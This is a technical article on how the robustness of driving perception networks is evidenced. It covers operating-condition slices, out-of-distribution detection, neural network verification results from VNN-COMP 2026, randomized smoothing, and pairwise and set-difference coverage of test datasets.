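# Slice Coverage Testing and Out-of-Distribution Detection as Evidence of Robustness for Perception Networks

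## Perception networks and what it means to call one robust

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into information about the surroundings, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, which pixels show road, or how far away a van is. A larger system, such as a car, a drone or a warehouse robot, acts on this information. Mathematical proofs cover only small parts of what such a network does, so developers who want to call one robust rely on two practical methods. Slice coverage testing divides the operating conditions into labelled subsets, called slices, checks which slices the test data include, and measures the error in each. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a function that runs beside the network, scores how familiar each input is, and raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar.

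### From pixels to a braking decision

Perception networks differ mainly in the form of their output. A classification network gives one label for a whole image, such as "stop sign". An object detection network gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so its output is about as large as its input. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that there are far too many possible functions from images to such dense outputs to analyse exhaustively. That is much of the reason evidence about these networks comes from tests.

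A pedestrian detector for city streets, for example, receives colour images from one forward camera and returns a box around each person it finds, labelled "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Its intended use can be urban Germany, in mixed-density traffic at speeds up to 60 km/h, as in *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a paper on choosing test slices by risk.

The boxes feed a world model, a running list of nearby road users that planning software uses to choose the car's path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three ways the list can be wrong. It can give a road user too low a speed, leave a person out, or show a pedestrian as a cyclist. A missed person is a false negative, and the car may not brake as a result. A false positive is a box around nothing, which may make the car brake hard with traffic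 behind it.

Aircraft and robots have the same basic structure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes autonomous systems in general as a sequence of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Perception networks do the understanding, and their errors pass to the later steps.

But many errors do no harm. Abrecht and colleagues follow a chain of events from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise in a vehicle with no broken parts. A triggering condition activates a dormant weakness in the network, the network produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. Their example is a stop sign whose design did not appear in the training data. The car may drive straight on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another that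 requires stopping.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to measure how loosely network errors and vehicle behaviour are connected. They applied 72 artificial disturbances, such as fog, glare and sensor noise, to camera and lidar data, first on recordings, then on the car's own hardware, and finally live on a full-size Volkswagen Passat driving along a public street. Some camera disturbances that looked mild on the recordings still led to lane departures or collisions in live driving. With lidar, the perception output degraded more consistently, but the degradation predicted driving failures poorly. Neither system resembles the pedestrian detector above (the camera network outputs steering commands directly, and the lidar software groups points by a geometric rule), so the gap between perception errors and driving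 failures may well differ in size there. Still, an error rate measured on recorded images is evidence about the network, and further work is needed to establish what it implies for the car's behaviour.

### Three meanings of "robust"

People use "robust" for at least three different properties, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the others.

A network is locally robust at an image *x* if tiny changes to *x* don't change its answer. Formally, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, where *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, ε is a fixed small size, and ‖·‖ is some measure of the size of a change, such as the largest change in any single pixel. For a network that outputs boxes, the definition must also specify how far a box may move and still count as the same answer. Much of the work on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about every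 input in a stated set, aims to prove local robustness. Networks can lack this property even when there is no attacker. Abrecht and colleagues describe detections that come and go over a short video although the frames barely differ, which makes it hard for software to track objects from one frame to the next.

Dusk changes nearly every pixel of a street scene by much more than a small ε, yet a person would label the scene the same way. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that the framework of small, norm-bounded perturbations cannot capture a wide range of natural phenomena. Even a proof of local robustness around each of ten thousand noon images therefore does not show that the network works at dusk. That requires robustness to distribution shift, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines as maintaining performance when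 the distribution of inputs changes. This property concerns error rates over many images, so a network can have it and still get some images wrong.

The change at issue here is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of correct labels for a given input, stays the same. For example, fog changes how a person looks in an image, but the correct label is still "person". Hodge and colleagues also list causes unrelated to weather: a camera that starts to produce blurred images, a data set that over-represents some conditions, and a car designed for American roads that is imported to the UK.

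Some changes in conditions reduce a network's performance much more than others. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies (networks that turn camera images into steering and throttle) and tested them in a simulator under conditions that differed from training in one, two or three respects. Going from day to night reduced performance by about 31%, as did going from rural to urban scenes. Changing the kind of road user reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. The losses did not simply add up. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful. A pedestrian detector would surely produce different figures, but for either kind of network, "robust to changed conditions" means little unless the conditions are specified.

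In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. The system is meant to detect when glare or airborne matter degrades the camera's view and warn the driver. In these nine crashes, it either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.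 The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requested more data from Tesla.

**Unfamiliar objects.** Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object that the network's training never covered. An example is someone on an electric scooter riding past the pedestrian detector, whose only labels are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", neither of which is right. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for a change in the meaning of an existing label, as when a developer decides to start counting scooter riders as pedestrians.

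Steady accuracy can't be the goal for these inputs, because none of the answers the network can give is correct. The network's confidence doesn't help much either. The usual confidence score, softmax, divides a total of 100% among the known classes and leaves no share for "none of these", and Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the answer is right. The most one can ask is that some part of the system detects that the input is unfamiliar and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, which is the purpose of an OOD detector.

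An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. Fog and scooter riders can both be out-of-distribution, but they may call for different responses, because a blurred but familiar sign might become clear in the next few frames, while a sign of an unknown type will stay unknown.

### Operating conditions and slices

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. Abrecht and colleagues use the definition common in the car industry, from the standard SAE J3016, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might be German city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day, at dusk and at night, in dry weather, rain or snow, but not in dense fog.

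An ODD describes in words what the network receives as pixels. No description can list every coat, shadow and reflection, so an ODD is always coarse. To make it usable for testing, engineers break it into dimensions. A dimension is one property with a finite list of values, such as time of day (day, dusk, night). A slice is the subset of inputs that share given values on one or more dimensions. "Night" is a slice, and "night and rain" is a narrower one. Slices can describe the person as well as the scene. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) gives an example that combines gender with degree of occlusion to select men who are more than 90% hidden.

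An average over a whole test set can hide a serious weakness in one slice. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 9,500 in daylight and 500 on rainy nights. If the detector misses 2% of the daylight group and 30% of the rainy-night group, it misses 340 people in all, or 3.4%. A reviewer who saw only that average might approve the detector without learning how often it fails on rainy nights.

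### Inside the ODD and still unfamiliar

What a network learns depends on its data and training, and it rarely matches the ODD. Hodge and colleagues draw the mismatch as nested regions. The largest, W, contains all the data the system could encounter in the world. C, the ODD, lies within W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned, lies within C. The area of C outside M is where the training data were too thin or contained errors. Patches inside M, labelled B, are further gaps caused by the model's structure or by how its developers trained it.

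Their examples concern a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. A rare European sign may lie in the grey area because it is part of the ODD but occurs in only a few training images. In their example for B, developers choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that has not learned one particular sign.

Hodge and colleagues call B out-of-distribution too. This stretches the term, since an input in B can look just like the training data and the model gets it wrong regardless. (Elsewhere they also attribute B partly to missing data, so the border between B and the grey area is less sharp than the drawing suggests.) The point matters in practice, because an OOD detector that compares inputs with the training data has little reason to react to a familiar-looking input. For the pedestrian detector, the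 regions might work out like this:

| Region | Example | Slice tests | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, apart from B | Adult crossing in daylight | Should find a low error rate | Should stay silent |
| B | Person half hidden by a parked car: common in the training images, missed anyway | Can expose the gap | Will often stay silent |
| C outside M | Wheelchair user at night in snow, almost absent from the training images | Can expose the gap, if the team has such images | Should raise an alarm |
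| W outside C | Street in dense fog | Do not normally reach it | Should raise an alarm |

Slice tests examine C because engineers define the slices from the ODD's description. The OOD detector should flag anything outside M, whether or not it belongs to the ODD. The two methods overlap in the grey area, where both have trouble because conditions that were too rare for the training set tend to be rare in the test set as well. The scooter rider probably belongs in the grey area too, since German cities have plenty of electric scooters but the developers' list of labels omits their riders.

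A street just across the Austrian border lies outside an ODD that covers only Germany, yet its images may look exactly like the training images. An OOD detector that works from pixels alone cannot be expected to flag it. A map and a position signal would be enough to show that the street is outside the ODD.

An out-of-distribution alarm indicates only that the developers' evidence may not apply to the current input. A car can handle a new situation well and can fail on an input that looks ordinary, so Hodge and colleagues rightly criticise papers that treat "out-of-distribution" as meaning "unsafe".

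Developers present that evidence in a safety case. BSI's vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A safety claim must state its scope because the evidence comes from particular conditions, and the guarantees may no longer hold once the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

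## What formal verification proves about a perception network and where it stops

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence a safety case could contain. Programs called verifiers produce proofs about neural networks, but most of these proofs concern local robustness around one image.

For a classification network, let *s*(*x*, *k*) be the score of class *k* on image *x*, and let *c* be the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at *x* if

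*s*(*x*′, *c*) − *s*(*x*′, *j*) > 0 for every class *j* ≠ *c* and every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any one colour value. A typical ε is 2/255, which lets each value move up or down by two of its 255 brightness steps. Testing every allowed image is impossible, because even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and five options for each make about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. A verifier instead calculates a lower bound on the score difference that holds for the whole set of images at once. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the property is proved.

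### Bounds first, then cases

Many image networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), and each ReLU is one neuron. A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) + 0.1

The task is to prove that *y* is positive for every *x* from 0 to 2. The claim is true because *y* rises from 0.1 to 1.1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1.1.

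The method that needs the least computation carries intervals forward through the network. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and 2 − 0 + 0.1 = 2.1. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative. No single input gives this lower bound, because it combines ReLU(*x*) = 0, which requires *x* = 0, with ReLU(*x* − 1) = 1, which requires *x* = 2.

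Linear bounds avoid this by keeping *x* in the formula. On this range ReLU(*x*) equals *x*, and ReLU(*x* − 1) never rises above the line *x*/2, which joins its end points. So *y* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1, and the proof succeeds. But if *x* can range from −1 to 2, both neurons have their kink inside the range. The line above ReLU(*x* − 1) becomes (*x* + 1)/3, the best line below ReLU(*x*) is *x*/3, and the resulting bound is *y* ≥ −0.23, although the true minimum is still 0.1.

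The verifier then splits the problem into two cases at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) is 0, so *y* is at least 0.1. Above 1, ReLU(*x*) is at least 1 and ReLU(*x* − 1) is at most 1, so *y* is at least 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1. Even plain intervals now prove the property in both cases, whether the range starts at 0 or at −1.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best-performing tools combine linear bounds with case splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make them as tight as it can. If that isn't enough, it splits on individual neurons and recalculates the bounds in each case.

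Every split turns one problem into two. If 30 neurons could be either on or off within the permitted set of images, there may be 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Usually many cases close early. In a search tree that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives as an example, splitting one neuron leaves only one of the two halves in need of a further split, so the verifier deals with three cases instead of four. Tighter bounds can also make splitting unnecessary. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents bounds which, without any splitting, outperform strong verifiers that do split. (Its tests limit the overall size of the change, summed over all pixels, rather than the change in each pixel.)

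### Why no known method is fast on every network

In their 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for solving any one of these problems would yield a fast method for all of them. For a network, the proposed solution is a counterexample, which can be checked quickly by running the network on it.

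Verification is linked to other hard problems through 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a network with one hidden layer can count the satisfied clauses. Fractional inputs can make the count wrong, but a second output can detect them because, for *x* between 0 and 1, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches the total when all inputs are 0 or 1 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

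This result is about the worst case for each network size. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 competing verifiers got all of them right.

The case that verification must take exponential time is also weaker than it looked a year ago. Many computer scientists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it. In response, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered an estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after AI proofs of a related conjecture. P ≠ NP would mean that no method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Whether it is true was still an open question in late November, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors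 swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. So the doubling describes how today's verifiers work, and nobody has proved that every method must behave that way.

### What verifiers handled in 2026

At VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. I would not read much into that percentage as far as perception is concerned. "Solved" includes finding a counterexample, which happened in 1,182 of those tasks, and almost a third of all tasks concern sentences instead of images. On the other hand, the proposers of several image benchmarks removed the easy cases beforehand. The winner's results on some of the image networks are more informative:

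| Network | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 object detector | Far fewer than YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

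The vision transformers have only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%, and the permitted change was one brightness step (ε = 1/255). Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That result needs confirmation, because the benchmark has hardly any tasks that would expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power. No tool proved any of them robust, even at the smallest change tested.

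The YOLO task comes closest to the pedestrian detector, but it replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and shrinks the images to 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires only that at least one box still predict the same object with enough confidence, so a network can satisfy it and still draw extra boxes around nothing. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors robust, concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

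Ladner and colleagues report the share of ordinary test images for which a proof succeeds, using six classifiers trained in ways meant to make proofs easier. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and was provably robust at ε = 2/255 on 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate (85.4%) but provably robust on only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the other, a difference large enough to account for the drop. For networks trained to withstand ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57% and the provable share to about 35%.

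A proof also depends on the verifier's code. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and even the winner had one. Rounding is one source of error, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has been proved correct, including how it handles rounding. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues instead check the proofs that a verifier produces.

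### Whether AI has moved the limit

Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the agent to build it in two months. With mostly known techniques, Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. That is impressive software engineering, but Vibecheck did poorly on roughly the same networks as α,β-CROWN, including the vision transformers, where it proved 111 of 200 tasks.

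The AI-written proofs that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 do not transfer easily to verifying perception networks. Many of them can be checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematics step by step. But a theorem about a particular network has to include the network, and Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash a proof assistant. AI may well still produce better bounds or a better search method. Because the hypothesis about 3-SAT was refuted, there is more room to improve search than theorists had expected.

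### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets around the size of the network by never looking inside it. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability at least *p* (above one half) under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change for any shift of the image smaller than

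*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *R* limits the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 image, that is less than half a brightness step each.

This guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, and holds only with high statistical confidence because the developer estimates *p* from samples. Object detectors need a variant because a majority vote doesn't work for box positions. *LipSSD* describes one called median smoothing, which gives guarantees for both box coordinates and classes, but notes that such methods are hard to deploy when detection must be fast. At 30 frames a second, a thousand noisy copies per frame would require running the network 30,000 times a second.

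### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with unlimited computing time, the developer of the pedestrian detector would need to state what to prove. The natural statement is "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network returns a box around the person". To use a verifier, the developer would have to write this as a formula about pixel values. No one has a formula for the set of pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, and such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

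The difficulty of stating what to verify is specific to perception. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify directly which advice is acceptable in which situations. When researchers first verified these networks, some tasks took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 tasks within about two minutes each. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the common language for such properties, whose new version can relate several networks to one another. But for a camera network, the inputs in the formula are still pixel values.

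Local robustness is a substitute for correctness. It assumes that every image within ε of a human-labelled image should have the same label. If the network misses the pedestrian in the labelled image, a proof of local robustness shows only that it also misses the pedestrian in every image within ε. A proof for a photograph of one street does not cover the next street, just as proofs for images taken at noon do not cover dusk.

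Increasing ε, the most that each pixel may change, cannot make a proof cover all the ways a street can look, because the robustness requirement becomes contradictory long before then. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within ε = 0.5 of every possible image. A network that was robust at that ε around both a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road would have to give the grey image both answers.

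### Proofs about fog, camera movement and whole systems

One response is to verify the network against realistic changes instead of small ones. Uniform fog, for example, is roughly *x*′ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *t**g*, where *g* is a plain grey image and *t* is the fog's density. Every pixel may change a lot, but the change depends only on *t*. A verifier can treat the formula as an extra layer in front of the network and split the range of *t* into short pieces. A change in brightness works the same way. The proof covers real fog only as far as the formula resembles it, and the formula ignores distance, whereas real fog hides faraway people first.

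Camera movement is harder to represent because pixel values do not change linearly as the camera turns. One VNN-COMP benchmark calculates each pixel's lowest and highest values during a small movement and lets every pixel vary independently within its range. This includes many images that no camera position could produce, much as the interval method combined *x* = 0 with *x* = 2. The winner proved 93 of 100 tasks and found counterexamples in six. But the movements were on the order of ten micrometres or 0.00025 degrees, and a car at 60 km/h travels ten micrometres in less than a millionth of a second.

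Other researchers train a second network to generate the images. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing by camera, a generator produces a view of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for variation in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs. The winner on this benchmark proved in 59 of 60 tasks that the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, and found a counterexample in the other. Engineers can then use the formulas and margins to analyse how the aircraft moves over time, which makes it feasible to prove properties of the whole closed loop of seeing, steering and moving.

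That is much more useful than local robustness, since it covers a range of positions rather than one photograph. However, it holds only for images the generator can produce. If no choice of the four numbers yields a vehicle parked on the taxiway, the proof does not apply when one is there. Failures are also hard to interpret. In another benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The winner proved eight of 21 tasks and found counterexamples in twelve, but a counterexample may result from an error in either network.

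### In what sense verification does not scale

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 tasks on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers about two thousand times smaller, which also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Verification time depends largely on how many neurons could be either on or off within the permitted set of inputs. That number tends to grow with the size of the network, how many inputs can vary, and how far they can vary. Verifiers can therefore handle a large network with a very small set of images, or a network of a few thousand parameters with every state of a simple control system. They run out of time when the network and the set are both large, as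 they would be for a full-size detector and a realistic range of street scenes. Better bounds and faster hardware can raise this limit.

Local robustness proofs cannot make up for the lack of a formal definition of a pedestrian. No matter how many test images a developer proves local robustness around, the proofs are evidence about other streets in the operational design domain (ODD) only to the extent that the test set represents those streets, which is a question of test coverage.

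## Dividing the operating conditions into slices and measuring coverage

To find out how much of an operational design domain (ODD) a test set covers, engineers turn the ODD into a table and count. They list the dimensions and their values, add rules that exclude impossible combinations, and set a required number of images for each remaining combination. Then they compare the requirement with the images they have. A short list for the pedestrian detector could look like this:

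| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | dry, rain, snow |
| Sun glare | no, yes |
| Person | adult, child, cyclist |
| Share of the person hidden | none, up to half, more than half |

The list gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 full combinations. A rule excludes sun glare at night, which removes 27 and leaves 135.

Both the list and the rules depend on judgement, and counting slices does not correct mistakes in either. If the list has no dimension for clothing, a test set with no dark coats can still reach 100% coverage. A wrong rule can also hide a gap, because excluded combinations are not counted. For example, an engineer who adds road surface as a dimension might exclude dry roads in rain, but the road under a bridge stays dry when it rains.

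The required number can be as low as one image per combination. One image shows only that the combination occurs, and estimating an error rate takes many more.

### Counting pairs and triples

Twenty dimensions with three values each have 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations, more than anyone can photograph and label. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, get around this by counting combinations of only a few dimensions at a time. Their measure, *k*-projection coverage, is t-way coverage with weights and rules added:

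coverage(*t*) = Σ min(*n*(*v*), *w*(*v*)) / Σ *w*(*v*)

Both sums run over every choice of *t* dimensions and every permitted combination *v* of their values. The number of images that show the combination is *n*(*v*), and the number required is *w*(*v*). Engineers give each value a weight, and *w*(*v*) is the product of the weights of the values in *v*. If "night" has weight 3 and "child" has weight 2, the pair "night and child" needs six images. Because of the minimum in the numerator, extra sunny images cannot make up for missing rainy ones. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the share of permitted combinations that occur at least once.

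With 20 dimensions of three values each, there are 190 ways to choose two dimensions and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 1,710 pairs. For triples, the total is 1,140 × 27 = 30,780. (The paper gives 10,260, which is 1,140 × 9 and apparently a mistake.) Covering every pair takes far fewer than 1,710 images, because each image contains 190 pairs.

Coverage falls quickly as *t* rises. Cheng and colleagues give an example with six data points, three dimensions of three values each, and a weight of 2 on every value. Three points share one combination of values, two share another, and one has a third, and the combinations have no values in common. In each dimension, the three values have 3, 2 and 1 points, and each requires 2. The surplus point doesn't count, so the data meet 5 of the 6 required points and 1-way coverage is 83%. Each of the 27 pairs of values requires four points,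 or 108 in all. Each data point counts towards three pairs, which gives only 18, so pairwise coverage is 17%.

A pair is permitted if at least one full combination containing it obeys every rule. Rules can jointly exclude a pair that no single rule excludes. Suppose one rule allows sun glare only when there is a gap in the clouds, and another allows snowfall only under full cloud cover. Together they exclude sun glare with snowfall. A program therefore has to solve a small satisfiability problem, similar to 3-SAT, for every pair.

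Choosing the best image to add next is also hard. Cheng and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one new image could raise 3-way coverage by a given amount, so they use a general-purpose optimisation program to choose. They tried it on six dimensions, such as weather, number of lanes and oncoming traffic. One rule excluded cars in the second lane of a one-lane road, which left 69 pairs of values to cover. They started from five images, and the program selected six more descriptions, which they made into images with a driving simulator. The 11 images covered all 69 pairs.

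### How 21 tests can cover every pair

A covering test set for pairs contains every permitted pair at least once. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues built one at Bosch for a scene in which a child walks into the road at a junction with traffic lights as a car approaches. Ten dimensions describe the scene, including time of day, street condition, sky, reflections on the road, and the person's contrast with the background, and they allow 11,520 full combinations. One rule, that a wet or icy street always shows reflections, removes a fifth of these combinations, leaving 9,216, but only two of the 323 pairs.

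PICT, an open-source program for this purpose, covered the remaining 321 pairs with 21 tests. At least 20 were needed, because the five street conditions and four times of day form 20 pairs, and one image can show only one of them. Covering all 2,217 triples took 73 tests.

The team already had eight scenarios of this kind, which covered 175 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT needed 15 additional tests to cover the rest, for a total of 23, only two more than starting from scratch. Gladisch and colleagues also chose tests at random, with 100 repetitions. On average, 21 random tests left about 28 pairs uncovered, and 50 tests left about three. With 100 tests, coverage was usually complete.

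They use random choice to imitate unplanned driving, but this probably overstates how well unplanned driving covers rare pairs of conditions. If every value of a dimension is equally likely, even the rarest pair appears in about one test in 20. On real roads, a cyclist in falling snow might appear in one image in 10,000. A 95% chance of including that pair at least once would then require about 30,000 independent images, and successive frames from one drive are far from independent.

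New dimensions also come up during development. In a larger model of roads and lanes, with 15 dimensions and about 1.8 trillion full combinations, PICT covered all 6,604 pairs with 420 tests. Adding road friction, with four values, raised the number of pairs to 7,088. When all the old tests had normal friction, PICT needed 63 new ones. In ten trials that instead assigned friction to the old tests at random, those tests nearly always covered the new pairs as well. Varying conditions widely can therefore cover dimensions that no one has listed yet.

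A covering test is only a description, such as "night, rain, child, low contrast". Someone still has to find, photograph or render a matching image, and whether the detector is tested fairly also depends on that image.

### Auditing two existing data sets

The same method can measure the coverage of existing datasets. Gladisch and colleagues applied it to Cityscapes, a collection of street images in which every pixel has a class label, and to a larger collection called AEV. Cityscapes has no detailed records of conditions such as weather, so they used the objects in the images instead. Each class, such as tunnel, truck or rider, became a dimension with two values, present or absent. A class counted as present if it filled at least 50 pixels.

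| Data set | Images | Dimensions | Pairs | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Most of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the Cityscapes training images are harmless gaps, because at least 195 of them involve three classes whose presence never varies. Every image includes part of the recording car and some pixels marked as outside the region of interest, and none has a licence-plate label. If the camera always has the car's bonnet in view, images without the bonnet would add nothing useful. Excluding these 195 pairs would raise coverage to about 98%.

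None of the validation images contains a tunnel, which is a more serious gap because the images cannot be used to test how a network performs in one. In AEV, every class appears at least once, and any two dimensions are missing at most one of their four pairs. The missing pairs mostly involve dirt from rain, speed bumps and the recording car.

A dataset could score 100% in such an audit and still lack many operating conditions. For example, no dimension describes lighting, so the data could all have been recorded by day.

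A single percentage also doesn't show where the gaps are. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommend looking at each pair of dimensions separately. In their example, four tests of a system with four yes-or-no inputs cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, but for one pair of inputs they cover only half. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker also report that tests written by hand by engineers at Bombardier Transportation covered, on average, 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. Those tests were for conventional software, where most known faults depend on only one or two inputs, which may not be true of perception networks.

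### Comparing one data set with another

Every percentage so far compares a data set with the full list of permitted combinations. Developers also need to know whether the test images, or the images from a new city, contain combinations that were absent from training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this, set-difference coverage. If *S* is the set of t-way combinations in the source data, usually the training set, and *T* is the set in the target data, the measure is

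|*T* \ *S*| / |*T*|,

the share of the target's combinations that do not occur in the source. It is 0 if the training data contain all of them and 1 if they contain none. Despite the name, a low value is the good result when the target is the place where the network will operate.

The measure depends on direction, meaning which data set is compared against which. Kuhn's slides *Assured Autonomy* describe a case where this mattered. The task was to decide whether a satellite image contains an aeroplane. A network trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a network trained on the 10,849 northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three ranges each, then compared which pairs of ranges from different features occurred in each set. The northern set was smaller but had more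 varied pairs. Of its pairs, 12% never occurred in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set.

This explanation is attractive, but it rests on two data sets and came after the result was known. A random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

For the pedestrian detector, the most useful comparison would be between the test set and recordings from cars in service. A value above zero would mean that some combinations occur on the road but were never tested, and the developers could list them. Comparing the test set with the training set is less informative if both came from a random split of the same recordings. The value will then be close to zero, because any combination that nobody recorded is missing from both sets.

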